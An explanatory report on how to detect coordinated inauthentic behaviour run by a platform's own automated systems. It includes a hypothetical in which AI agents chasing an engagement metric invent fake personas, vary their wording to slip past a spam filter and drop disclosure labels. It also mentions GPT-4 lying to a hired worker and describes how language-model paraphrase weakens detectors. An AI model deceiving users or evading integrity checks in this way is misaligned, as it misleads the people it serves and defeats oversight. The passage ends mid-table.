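# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour that originates from a platform's own automated systems

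## What is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and how can a platform's own systems produce it?

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is activity by several accounts that act together while deceiving people about who runs them or why. Social networks use this term, or a similar one, for the groups of fake accounts that governments, political groups and companies set up to look like ordinary people. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2026) describes a typical case from October 2025, when Google closed eight YouTube channels that it linked to Russia and that criticised Moldova in Romanian. Such a campaign is also an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour, often through accounts that hide who runs them.

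Outsiders usually run coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the platform looks for it with its integrity system, which is the classifiers, rules and staff that find and act on fake accounts, spam and manipulation. But platforms now also run their own software that can post, reply, message, react or create accounts on the service. Such software is an internal automated system, and any account that the company or its software controls is a platform-run account, whether or not it is labelled. If some platform-run accounts hid their operator and worked together, the company would be the suspect, would hold the evidence and would probably run the investigation. There is no public evidence of a large social network running a covert, coordinated network of AI accounts, but the components exist, some of them in products with millions of users.

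### How the platforms define it

The best-known definition comes from Facebook, now Meta. In October 2019 Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described coordinated inauthentic behaviour in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* as accounts and Pages that act as a group and deceive people about their identity and activities. The formal rule, which survives in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, defined inauthentic behaviour as using accounts, Pages, groups or events to deceive users or the company about who was behind the activity, where they came from or what they wanted. It also covered deception about a post's popularity or origin or a community's purpose, and the use of these assets to evade enforcement. The behaviour was coordinated when several of these assets worked together and fake accounts were central to the operation.

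Gleicher explained that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if a genuine audience shared it. The company therefore acts on behaviour, regardless of who the actor is or what the posts say. Gleicher's list of offenders already included commercial companies. Gleicher was plainly writing about outsiders, but taken literally, the rule has no exception for the platform itself.

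Meta has since reworded the rule several times. It now defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a "particularly sophisticated" form of inauthentic behaviour in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta dropped an earlier requirement that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. It also shortened the list of forbidden deceptions, keeping those about identity and origin but removing those about purpose, popularity and the ownership or control of an asset. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard for advertising still bars advertisers from using inauthentic assets to deceive people about the popularity or purpose of their content, as well as its origin.

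X's *Authenticity* (2025) combines several older policies on spam, impersonation and manipulated media without changing their language, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*. TikTok uses the term "covert influence operations", and the wording below comes from the guidelines attached to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). A newer edition of those guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026. The changes that an automated tracker detected, listed in ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, concern regulated goods.

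| Wording | Coordination | Deception | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleicher, 2019 | Accounts and Pages working together | About who they are and what they are doing | Manipulating public debate is the stated worry, but the formal rule does not require it |
| Meta, current | A network under the control of the same person or people | False identities, plus adversarial methods of evading detection or appearing authentic | Deceiving Meta or its users, or evading enforcement |
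| X, 2025 | Multiple accounts pushing the same or similar content | Accounts not transparent about source, identity and popularity | An effect: artificially influencing conversations or disrupting X |
| TikTok, 2025 | Networks of accounts working together | Misleading people or TikTok's systems | Strategically influencing public discussion |

People can coordinate without deceiving anyone, as when a trade union asks its members to post on the same day, and X expressly allows coordination in support of a cause. A person who poses as a doctor deceives others without coordinating with anyone. Coordination is easier to measure than deception. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Chenning Sun, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues link users who post in synchrony, repeat similar stretches of speech or reuse the same media, then prune the network until dense clusters remain. Such a cluster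 is evidence that the accounts behave alike, but it takes further evidence to establish who runs them and whether they hide it.

The companies disagree most about purpose, which matters here because a platform would most likely run hidden accounts for commercial reasons, such as making groups busier and visits longer. Accounts that chat about gardening to keep people on the app would probably fall outside TikTok's definition of a covert influence operation, but they would still violate its separate bans on posing as a fake person and on using bots to increase likes or shares. Meta's current wording could cover them because it no longer mentions public debate.

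All three rulebooks are aimed at people outside the company. X's rules address "you", the user, and define unauthorised automation by reference to X's own Developer Policy, so no one else can refuse permission for automation that X runs itself. Meta's rules refer to deceiving "Meta or our users", but only deceiving users fits accounts that Meta runs itself. TikTok comes closest to covering itself, because it says its policies apply to all accounts on the platform, but TikTok also enforces them. The EU Digital Services Act (DSA) adds legal duties for online platforms, the heaviest of them for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In each EU country, a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator supervises compliance with the Act and vets researchers who seek non-public data from very large platforms.

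### Software that can post

Internal automated systems come in several kinds, and they differ mostly in how much an ordinary user can tell about who is acting.

- Labelled AI characters have a name, a picture and a personality, and the company presents them as artificial. Meta has offered such characters on its apps.
- Official chatbots reply in public under the company's own brand, as Grok does on X when a user tags it in a thread.
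- Agents that act through a user's account do errands in that user's name. Meta's Muse is the leading example.
- Test accounts let engineers check that the service works. One scripted account might post a comment every minute while another confirms that it arrived.
- Undisclosed platform-run accounts look like ordinary members. Here the example has to be invented: a friendly neighbour in a local group who asks about leaking gutters and is in fact the platform's software.

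Muse, an agent Meta launched on 8 September 2026, shows how far the third kind has come. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. A person states a goal, and Muse helps turn it into a plan. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it then advances the work on its own, even after the person closes the app. It can fill out forms and negotiate. Meta is offering the public a consumer product that works under a broad mandate, in which the person sets a general goal and leaves the means to the agent.

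Muse also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*. In November, Meta added it to Instagram's direct messages, alongside the older Meta AI chatbot. Muse had passed 10 million users a month earlier, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram*.

Meta has built checks around its agent, Muse. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The user sees an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, and Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. ETV Bharat's *Instagram Adds Muse AI Agent To DMs For Chat Summaries* (2026) reports Meta's promise that Muse on Instagram will not share, publish or send anything without the user's approval. Some "low-risk" tasks don't need approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send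 emails*.

If those checks hold, Muse is a poor candidate for coordinated inauthentic behaviour by the company, since the user sets the goal, owns the account and gives final approval. However, the protections Meta describes are for the agent's owner, and the launch announcement doesn't mention any marking that would tell recipients an agent wrote a message. The same system would also work just as well with a goal set by the company.

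In March 2026 Meta also announced the purchase of Moltbook, a social network built exclusively for AI agents, to which people send agents that they run on their own computers. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quotes Meta as saying the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". The article also reports doubts about the authenticity of Moltbook's posts in its first week. Neither Muse nor Moltbook is evidence of covert activity, but they show a large social media company investing quickly in agents that act and post.

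Coordinated inauthentic behaviour involves a false speaker, so a feed algorithm's ranking of members' posts does not count, because the posts still come from the people whose names they carry. This is true even though the algorithm may promote some posts and bury others unfairly or in secret, and may affect opinion more than a few hundred fake accounts could. A "like" from an undisclosed platform-run account does count, even though it works by moving a post up the ranking, because the account poses as a person with a preference.

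### Ordered and unasked

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 quiet discussion groups, on topics such as gardening, local news and old motorcycles, and uses 200 AI agents to revive them. Each agent has its own account and joins 20 groups, which puts four agents in every group. If each agent posts twice a week in each of its groups, together they write 8,000 posts a week.

In the ordered version, a product manager instructs the agents to pose as local hobbyists, ask questions, answer one another, vary their style and never mention that they are software. Those instructions are evidence of coordination, deception and purpose. Meta's current definition fits almost word for word, because false identities are central to the plan and the varied style is meant to make the accounts appear authentic. Only the word "adversarial" fits poorly, because the platform allowed the accounts and they have no need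 to work against its integrity system.

In the version where nobody at the company asks for invented neighbours, the manager only tells the agents to raise the number of members who post each week by writing posts and replies. One agent starts with a discussion question, signed as the group's AI helper, and two members answer. It then tries a first-person story about a gutter that leaked in the night, and eleven answer. The agents share a memory of what has worked, so the other 199 start telling stories too. The spam filter catches stories that are too alike, so the ones that remain differ in wording. Agents begin to reply to each other, because members are more likely to join a thread that already has replies. After a month, the groups contain much the same invented neighbours as in the ordered version.

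That sequence can happen without any wish to deceive, because a metric rewarded some posts over others and the agents were free to follow it. This makes definitions based on intent hard to apply. Meta's rule describes a network with "the goal of deceiving", and it is hard to say whose goal that would be here. X's wording fits better because it is based on the effect on conversations. A company that orders the behaviour knows it is deceiving its users, but if the agents start it unasked, the company's own integrity staff may be among those deceived. "Deceiving Meta" would therefore describe the unasked case more literally than the ordered one. A definition based on what accounts do, acting together while deceiving people about who runs them or why, covers both cases.

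A member of the group could not tell whether the company ordered the behaviour or its agents arrived at it unasked, but the company's records would differ. If the company ordered it, an investigator may find an instruction in a prompt or an email. Otherwise, the investigator will find an innocuous goal and have to reconstruct what each agent tried and what the metric rewarded.

Some cases fall between deliberate and accidental. Suppose an analyst reads the logs in week six, finds the invented neighbours and reports them. The manager sees that posting is up by a third and leaves the agents running. From then on, the company is choosing to keep personas that nobody ordered.

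### What a label changes

Labelling all 200 accounts would remove the deception about who operates them if the label named the company and appeared wherever readers see the posts. A badge on the profile page does little for a member who reads the comment in a notification, and the word "AI" alone doesn't show whether the account belongs to the platform, an advertiser or a hobbyist. Labels on content, such as the one TikTok requires on realistic AI-generated scenes and people, show how a video was made but not who runs the account.

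Even clear labels on automated accounts don't show whether the accounts are acting independently. If four labelled agents in a group praise the same lawnmower, their posts look like four separate judgments, though one instruction or shared memory may have produced them all. The group's activity counter also includes these posts, so visitors overestimate how many people care about the topic. Facebook's 2019 rule explicitly mentioned deception about popularity. Meta's current wording for ordinary users no longer does, so it probably would not cover a large set of honestly labelled accounts that made inactive groups look active.

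It also matters who applies the label. If an agent with a broad mandate can decide whether to label its posts, and labelled posts draw fewer replies, the process that produced the gutter stories will tend to drop the label too.

Agents like Muse raise a subtler problem because the account is genuine. If a user reads and approves an invitation that Muse drafted, the user has sent it, roughly as a manager sends a letter that a secretary typed. If a later version of Muse carried on the whole conversation alone, the name on the account would still be accurate, but the user's friend would be wrong about who was talking.

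## Have platforms run deceptive automated accounts, and who found them out?

Some platforms have run deceptive automated accounts. The dating site Ashley Madison ran tens of thousands of fake female profiles for years. US authorities have accused two anonymous-messaging apps, NGL and Sendit, of writing messages to their users and passing them off as messages from friends. Former employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, say it filled an earlier app, Flipagram, with fake accounts copied from real people. These services were far smaller than Facebook or X, and nothing they used resembled a modern AI agent, but these cases show what such conduct looks like and what evidence is needed to prove it.

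### Ashley Madison's fake women

Ashley Madison is a site for married people who want affairs. Women could use it for free, while men had to buy credits before they could write to anyone. The company therefore made money when men bought credits to answer messages from women's accounts, even if those accounts were fake.

In July 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team broke into the company's network, and in August they published data on more than 36 million users. A second release contained source code and company email. Seven years later, KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that little was publicly known about who the hackers were or what they really wanted.

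Annalee Newitz, then editor of the technology site Gizmodo, searched the emails. Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison* quotes managers discussing "angels", the fake profiles that the company paid people to build. A July 2013 status report recorded 500 finished angels for India and set deadlines for the Netherlands, Portugal and Hong Kong. When one employee asked about reusing photos in different states, a colleague refused because members travel and might spot the duplicates. The same colleague objected that a batch of profiles looked too alike because they all left ethnicity blank.

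In the source code, an angel profile lay dormant until a program that the engineers called an "engager" used it to contact a man. The engineers randomised the start times so that the engagers would not all appear at once, and a comment in the code called for a chat engager in every state that had non-paying men. Most of the opening lines were crude variations on "hi", with an occasional "anybody home? lol". The engineers also exempted the company's own bots from the site's spam sweeps, which would otherwise have deleted them.

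Newitz's first attempt to measure this went wrong. The leaked member table had three columns with names like "bc_email_last_time" and "bc_chat_last_time". After consulting two analysts, Newitz took them to record when a member had last checked messages or tried to start a chat. Millions of men had a date in those columns, and hardly any women did. Partly on that basis, Newitz concluded that at most about 12,000 of the site's 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active users. Fortune (2015) quoted a company statement objecting that the reporter had "made incorrect assumptions about the meaning of fields" in the data.

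The company was right about that. A software developer named Jake Perkowski and a Gizmodo commenter known as Mr. Falcon had read the source code and found that the engager wrote to the columns, recording the date each time it contacted a member. The columns held no record of human activity. The code also referred to 550 data tables, of which the hackers had released four, so the records of what real women did were missing. Newitz published a correction on 31 August, five days after the first article.

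The correction left no usable estimate of the number of real women, but it showed that the same columns recorded the bots' activity. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* concluded from them that bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the site's 31 million men and had approached about 11 million in chat. Few women had dates in the columns because the bots almost never wrote to women. In 2016, Quartz's *Ashley Madison, the dating site for adulterers, is being investigated* still repeated the mistaken reading, contrasting 20 million men who had checked their inboxes with 1,492 women.

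Perkowski also pointed Newitz to a column called "ishost", in which a 1 marked a bot. It marked 70,572 accounts, 70,529 of them female and 43 male. As further evidence, many of the accounts had ashleymadison.com email addresses, and tens of thousands had IP addresses suggesting that someone at the company's office had created them. These accounts made up little more than 1% of the female profiles, but bots had written to about two thirds of the men, so counting accounts alone would have badly understated their effect.

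The company presumably needed the ishost marker so that its software could distinguish the profiles it could use from those that belonged to customers. A platform that ran hidden accounts today would probably need a similar marker, which would be more useful to an investigator with database access than any analysis of writing style.

Users had long suspected the bots, and given greetings like these, it is odd that nobody proved it sooner. Timberg (2015), in *The (very human) secret of Ashley Madison's fembot success*, suggests that secrecy protected the scheme. Men who compared their messages would have noticed how alike they were, but men looking for an affair rarely show each other their messages. This is a plausible guess, and it would apply to any service where each user sees only a private inbox.

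### What the FTC and the auditors added

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued in December 2016. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) counts 28,417 "engager profiles" on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. According to the FTC, staff made them from the photographs and details of real members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent "winks", automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits. The FTC said customers could not tell them from real profiles because both contained the same kind of information.

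The FTC's figure is about 40% of the number in the leaked database, and the complaint doesn't discuss the gap. The figures most likely differ because the FTC counted the profiles on the site in a single year, whereas the leaked table ran to mid-2015 and may have kept hosts that the company had stopped using. The FTC also defined engager profiles as those created by the company's staff, which could leave out profiles bought from contractors. A summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *One Less (Regulator) Affair for AshleyMadison.com*, gives a third number, 24,414, which is probably a typing error for 28,414, the number of female profiles in the complaint.

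Only one of the complaint's five counts concerned the fake women. The rest were about data security and the deletion of profiles, and the FTC (2016) presented the settlement mainly as a response to a data breach. The settlement imposed a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it because of the company's finances. The company paid about $1.66 million, half to the FTC and half to the states in the case. The site's estimated US revenue in 2015 was $47.4 million. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

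The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) bars the company from misleading US users about how much it uses engager profiles, which profiles it created and how many real women the site has. It doesn't ban the profiles. It requires an independent professional to assess the company every two years for 20 years, but only on data security. The FTC can check for fake profiles by demanding sworn reports and documents, interviewing staff and posing as a customer. Posing as a customer would be of limited use if customers could not tell fake profiles from real ones, as the FTC had said.

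By then the company had already admitted using bots. Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters*, recounts that it hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young after the hack and confirmed the use of bots in July 2016, based on the firm's report. Morris also cites internal documents found by Newitz, according to which 80% of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. The company's president said that bots were widespread in the industry. Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*, also describes fake profiles on dating sites far beyond Ashley Madison, though operators don't create every fake profile on their sites.

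The company said it had shut down the fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014, and the FTC's complaint also gives August 2014 as the end of the practice. *Ashley Madison parent company Avid Life Media facing 'fembot' investigation* (IBTimes UK) reported that Ernst & Young found evidence of bots still contacting some paying US users until late 2015, more than a year later. Access to the company's systems let the auditors find activity that the company's account had left out. Engadget (2018) reported that a later Ernst & Young report verified that the bots were gone. That is better evidence than the company's word, although the auditor was working for the company.

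### Messages from friends who had not written

NGL and Sendit work in much the same way. A user, often a teenager, posts a link on Instagram or Snapchat that invites anonymous messages. Friends reply, and the app conceals their names but sells a weekly subscription that it says will reveal them. As with Ashley Madison's credits, a fake message can earn the company as much as a real one. The deception is even easier here, because the app hides every sender and a fake message needs no fake profile. These cases are close analogies to coordinated inauthentic behaviour rather than textbook examples, because in each one a single company posed as many people without needing many accounts.

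NGL launched in 2021 and at first attracted little interest. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that in 2022 it began sending computer-generated messages such as "are you straight?" to people who had posted a prompt. Users who paid up to $9.99 a week to learn the sender's name got only hints, such as the time of the message or the type of phone.

Users complained, and the executives' chats were evidence of what they knew. In one chat that the FTC quotes, a co-founder said that some people shared their link every day and "all they get is fake questions". The head of product summed up the firm's view of the complaints as "Lol suckers". In July 2024, NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The settlement also forbids them to misrepresent who sent a message on any app, including a successor to NGL. The FTC credited Fairplay,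 a children's advocacy group, and the campaigner Kristin Bride with "invaluable assistance". Customers had until April 2026 to claim refunds, and the FTC expected to pay them this year.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which followed a referral from the FTC, alleges that Sendit's maker, Iconic Hearts, sent about 279 million fake messages between early 2021 and late 2024. Staff called them "engagement posts" and chose them from a list of just over 175 lines. Each line was therefore used roughly 1.6 million times on average, which would be obvious in the company's database but very hard for a teenager to detect from their own inbox.

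The complaint also describes a simple test. In November 2023 a Sendit user shared a prompt so that nobody else could see it, but still received three replies, including "your smile is cute:))". The user then bought the subscription and got the same hint for all three, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. Since no friend had seen the prompt, the replies must have come from the app. The test worked without a leak or access to internal records because the tester could rule out a human audience, which is much harder in a public group where any stranger might reply.

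In February 2022, Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store after many complaints and refund requests. According to the complaint, chief executive Hunter Rice assured Apple that real people would send all the messages, but the fake ones continued for more than two years. They continued even after the FTC told the company in July 2023 that it was under investigation.

Sendit's makers moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the government had taken its allegations from the NGL case without facts showing that Sendit sent fabricated messages to children under 13, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026). The court refused to dismiss the case on 13 April 2026, and the defendants filed their answer on 7 May (FTC, 2026). The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not establish the allegations. Sendit's maker had itself sued NGL in 2022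 for copying its features, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC targets Sendit app for alleged child data collection and deceptive practices* lists fake messages among those features. If that is right, the practice appeared in a court filing three years before the government acted against Sendit.

### ByteDance and the copied accounts

The evidence on ByteDance is weaker because it comes from insiders and no court has tested it. In BuzzFeed News' *ByteDance Made Fake Accounts With Content Scraped From Instagram and Snapchat* (2022), four former employees say that after ByteDance bought the video app Flipagram in January 2017, an engineering team in China copied videos, usernames, profile pictures and descriptions from other services. They say the team uploaded this material to Flipagram without the owners' knowledge. One of them said hundreds of thousands of accounts were affected. An internal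 document set out a plan to copy more than 10,000 videos a day in the highest-priority countries.

The internal documents the reporters saw use the term "fake accounts" and give reasons for creating them. The company could use the accounts to test which videos did well, and real users could become more popular by imitating the copied videos. Another document describes a cap on views of copied videos, which one former employee said was meant to keep them from overwhelming real users' posts. Three of the employees said the company also inflated like and view counts so that creators would feel more popular than they were.

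Some people whose accounts the company had copied noticed and complained, as did parents who found their children on an app the family had never heard of. According to the former employees, staff had instructions to delete the account or hand it over, and to tell the person that Flipagram could not stop a user or a fan from uploading someone else's videos. The complaints were correct, but the company blamed an outsider who did not exist, and ordinary users had no way to check that explanation.

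Brian Dilley, Flipagram's chief technology officer until October 2017, said he was positive that the company had not done this. ByteDance neither confirmed nor denied it, and replied only that the app had closed years ago and had no connection to its current products. The former employees differ on some details. One doubted that Instagram was a source because many of its videos were square, while another remembered discussions about resizing videos and removing watermarks. Even so, four witnesses agree on the main point and several documents support it, so the account is more likely true than not. In this account, scripts reposted material made by people, and no AI persona was involved.

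### Meta's characters and Grok

Two better-known episodes involved accounts whose operator was publicly known. In January 2025 Meta removed 28 AI characters from Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, whose profile described a "proud Black queer momma of two". The profiles dated from 2023 and were labelled "AI managed by Meta". 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that users almost universally ignored them and that the remaining ones had posted nothing since April 2024. People went looking for them only after a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Many mistook the old profiles for part of this new plan.

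Users then found they could not block the characters. Meta called this a bug and said it was deleting the accounts to fix it, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar*. When the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its creators, the chatbot replied that they were predominantly white and included no Black people. A chatbot will produce a plausible answer to such a question whether or not it has any information about the staff, so an account's statements about its own origin are poor evidence, even when the company runs the account. Many readers nonetheless took Liv's reply as an admission.

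Grok's account on X is just as openly artificial. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about other things. Its developer, xAI, which also owned X by then, said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts and tighten its review of changes. On 8 July the account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a code update, live for about 16 hours, that had fed instructions to the bot. The instructions were to reply like a human, match the tone of the post it was answering and not worry about offending people. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts.

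Neither Meta's characters nor Grok was covert, because readers knew, or could easily find out, that the company's own software was writing. A single branded account such as Grok's is also not a network. But the May episode shows that readers can learn little about an account's purpose from its label. Although the posts were clearly Grok's, nobody outside xAI could see who had changed its instructions or why. The public explanation of both episodes comes from xAI.

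### Who made the discoveries

| Case | Was the operator hidden? | What brought it to light | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Madison | Yes | A criminal leak, which a reporter and two readers analysed | The company confirmed it had used bots; it settled with the FTC without admitting the allegations |
| NGL | Yes | Users' complaints, then regulators who obtained internal chats | Settled for $5 million |
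| Sendit | Yes, allegedly | Users' complaints, a test with an unseen prompt and an FTC investigation | Before a court |
| Flipagram | Yes, allegedly | Complaints from people it had copied, then former employees who spoke to a reporter | The former technology chief denies it |
| Meta's AI characters | No | Users and reporters, after an executive's interview | Meta acknowledged and removed them |
| Grok | No | Users who read its replies | xAI acknowledged both episodes |

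The public did not learn of the activity in any of the four hidden cases from the platform's own integrity system. This is weak evidence about the quality of the detectors, because people inside the companies already knew, or are said to have known. At Ashley Madison, they had even set the spam filter to ignore the bots.

All four cases also involved orders from people in charge, if the allegations are true. But software can also start deceiving people without orders. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, although nobody had told it to lie. No public case shows a network of a platform's own accounts doing this, as the gardening agents with a broad mandate did in the invented example. It may never have happened, or it may have gone undetected, because leaked emails, careless chats and former employees can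 expose a scheme only if somebody knew about it, and nobody might know what such agents were doing.

Payments also helped expose Ashley Madison, NGL and Sendit. All three charged the people they deceived, which led to refund requests and gave a consumer-protection agency a reason to look. A hidden account that only makes a quiet group seem livelier doesn't charge anyone, and its readers may never feel they have anything to complain about.

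The table therefore can't show how common the practice is or which method of discovery works best. It includes only schemes that somebody exposed, so it omits networks that are still undiscovered and those that a platform's own staff found and quietly switched off. The schemes it does include may have been unusually crude or exposed by chance.

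## How are bots and influence operations detected today?

To find fake accounts run by outsiders, platforms combine evidence about how each account is set up and used, how the accounts relate to one another, what they post, and what people outside the company have noticed. They need several kinds of evidence because each piece usually has an innocent explanation. A foreign phone number may belong to a traveller, and two people who share the same links may read the same newspaper.

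### Accounts, networks, content and tips

Account signals include the phone number or email address used at registration, the device, the IP address that identifies the internet connection, and the hours when the account is active. Some are available before the account posts anything. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the example of a machine-made Hindi name that is unpronounceable because it consists of repeated consonants. Careful operators can fake most of these signals. One Iranian network in the report used clean devices and proxy IP addresses, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. A Russian network registered phone numbers that matched the places where its invented people supposedly lived.

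Network signals come from comparing accounts to see who follows whom, who shares the same link and who acts in the same minute. Before Hungary's 2026 election, operators in Russia renamed a set of dormant Facebook Pages all at once, including some they had created months in advance. One renamed Page would be weak evidence of coordination, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for several unrelated owners to rename theirs at the same time.

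Content signals are features of the posts themselves, such as copied wording, repeated images or links to the same obscure website. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria was exposed partly because different accounts posted identical stories in very quick succession. AI-generated pictures and text are a much less useful clue than they used to be. Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its 2026 report, but many honest people now post generated pictures too.

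Finally, a platform may get a tip from a government, a journalist, a researcher or another company. In 2026, information from OpenAI led Meta to the "International Burke Institute", an invented think tank that Russian operators had given fake analysts and an index of national sovereignty. Records of past campaigns can also help. The Record reports that Meta detected an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages in late 2025 through the network's coordinated behaviour and its links to operations Meta already knew about.

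### From shared links to a suspicious cluster

Researchers outside the platforms rarely see devices or IP addresses, so they mostly work with public posts. Their standard tool is a coordination network, which *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls a latent coordination network. It assumes that genuine users are at least a little different from one another in what they do online. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, applied the method to more than 10 million posts about the US election from X, Telegram and Facebook. For links, it works like this:

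1. Make a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and mark who shared what. Cinus and colleagues kept only accounts that had shared at least 10 different links, and dropped the most common and the rarest links.
2. Give rare links more weight. The usual formula, TF-IDF, multiplies each entry by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link.
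3. Compare every pair of accounts by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with no links in common to 1 for accounts with the same pattern of sharing.
4. Connect the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and delete the other connections.
5. Look for dense clusters in what remains. Cinus and colleagues also removed accounts with low eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when an account resembles many others that themselves resemble many others.

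Suppose two accounts each share 20 links from a pool of 1,000, with 12 links in common. Without weights, cosine similarity is the number of common links divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, so here it is 12 / √(20 × 20) = 0.6. If both accounts had picked their links at random, each of the first account's 20 links would have a 20 in 1,000 chance of being on the other's list, so the expected overlap would be 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 links. The probability of 12 or more common links would be less than one in 100 quadrillion.

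That rules out chance, but people don't pick links at random. Some links are much more popular than others, so the weights matter. Say the study covers 10,000 accounts. A front-page story that 2,000 of them shared gets a weight of ln(10,000 / 2,000) = 1.61, while an obscure page that only 10 shared gets ln(10,000 / 10) = 6.91. If the 12 common links are all front-page stories and each account's other eight are obscure, the similarity drops from 0.6 to 0.08. If the 12 common links are the obscure ones and the rest are front-page stories, it rises to 0.97. The same overlap can therefore be very weak or strong evidence of coordination, depending on how popular the shared links are.

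The threshold is harder to justify. For their link networks, Cinus and colleagues gradually raised the cut-offs for similarity and centrality together and looked for the point where even the loosest remaining cluster became much denser. They chose this cautious rule to avoid accusing ordinary users. For text, they compared the meaning of posts written within a day of each other and kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95. They found accounts on Telegram and X that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media, but they had no list of accounts known to be coordinated to check the results against.

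A dense cluster of accounts might also be a protest movement or a fan club. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. A cluster of agents therefore doesn't prove that anyone told them to coordinate.

### Two systems built inside Facebook

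Platforms can do better than this because they hold the private data. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system they built and ran at Facebook and Instagram to find accounts that did the same thing at about the same time. It recorded every action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which could be the IP address the action came from or its target, such as the Instagram user the account followed. Two actions matched if they had the same constraint and happened within, for example, an hour of each other.

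SynchroTrap then measured how alike two accounts were by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions either account had performed. The two accounts in the worked example share 12 of 28 distinct links, so their similarity would be 0.43. An account joined a group if it was similar enough to any one member, and the system marked groups above a certain size as malicious.

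In one month SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security staff checked a random sample and judged that over 99% of those accounts were rightly caught. That figure doesn't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed, but it is impressive given that the system had to pick campaigns of a few thousand accounts out of more than 600 million daily users.

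Cao and colleagues think attackers' accounts act at roughly the same time because of money. Machines cost money to rent, so attackers run many accounts from a few machines in a limited time, and their customers want a set number of likes by a deadline. A platform that ran the accounts itself would face much less of this pressure. An attacker could evade SynchroTrap by spreading actions out over time, but would then get less done, so SynchroTrap limited even attackers it did not catch.

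Facebook's later system, Deep Entity Classification, addressed a different weakness. VentureBeat (2019) explains that older classifiers looked at features of the account itself, such as its age, location and number of friends, which attackers can learn to imitate. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the new system also examined the users, groups and pages around an account. It used more than 20,000 of these "deep features", according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Attackers can write convincing profiles, but they have much less control over the habits and friends of the strangers who accept their friend requests.

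Deep Entity Classification judged the accounts that had got past hand-written rules and simpler models, which tried to block fake accounts before they became active, according to MIT Technology Review. VentureBeat reported that the system had reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 20% in two years. Even so, Xu and colleagues estimate in their slides that about 5% of monthly active users were still abusive accounts. They also say that Facebook took down 1.3 billion such accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. The large totals that platforms publish therefore consist mainly of crude attempts that failed at once, and are a poor guide to how well a platform finds accounts that get past the early checks.

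### What language models do to text similarity

A campaign used to need either many writers or a lot of copying, and copying is easy to detect. A language model can now write a different version of the same message for every account at almost no cost. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how this affects detection. The study added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels to a dataset of real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, without posting anything on Telegram itself. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed an invented claim.

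Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it can find | Score | Campaign that weakens or defeats it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
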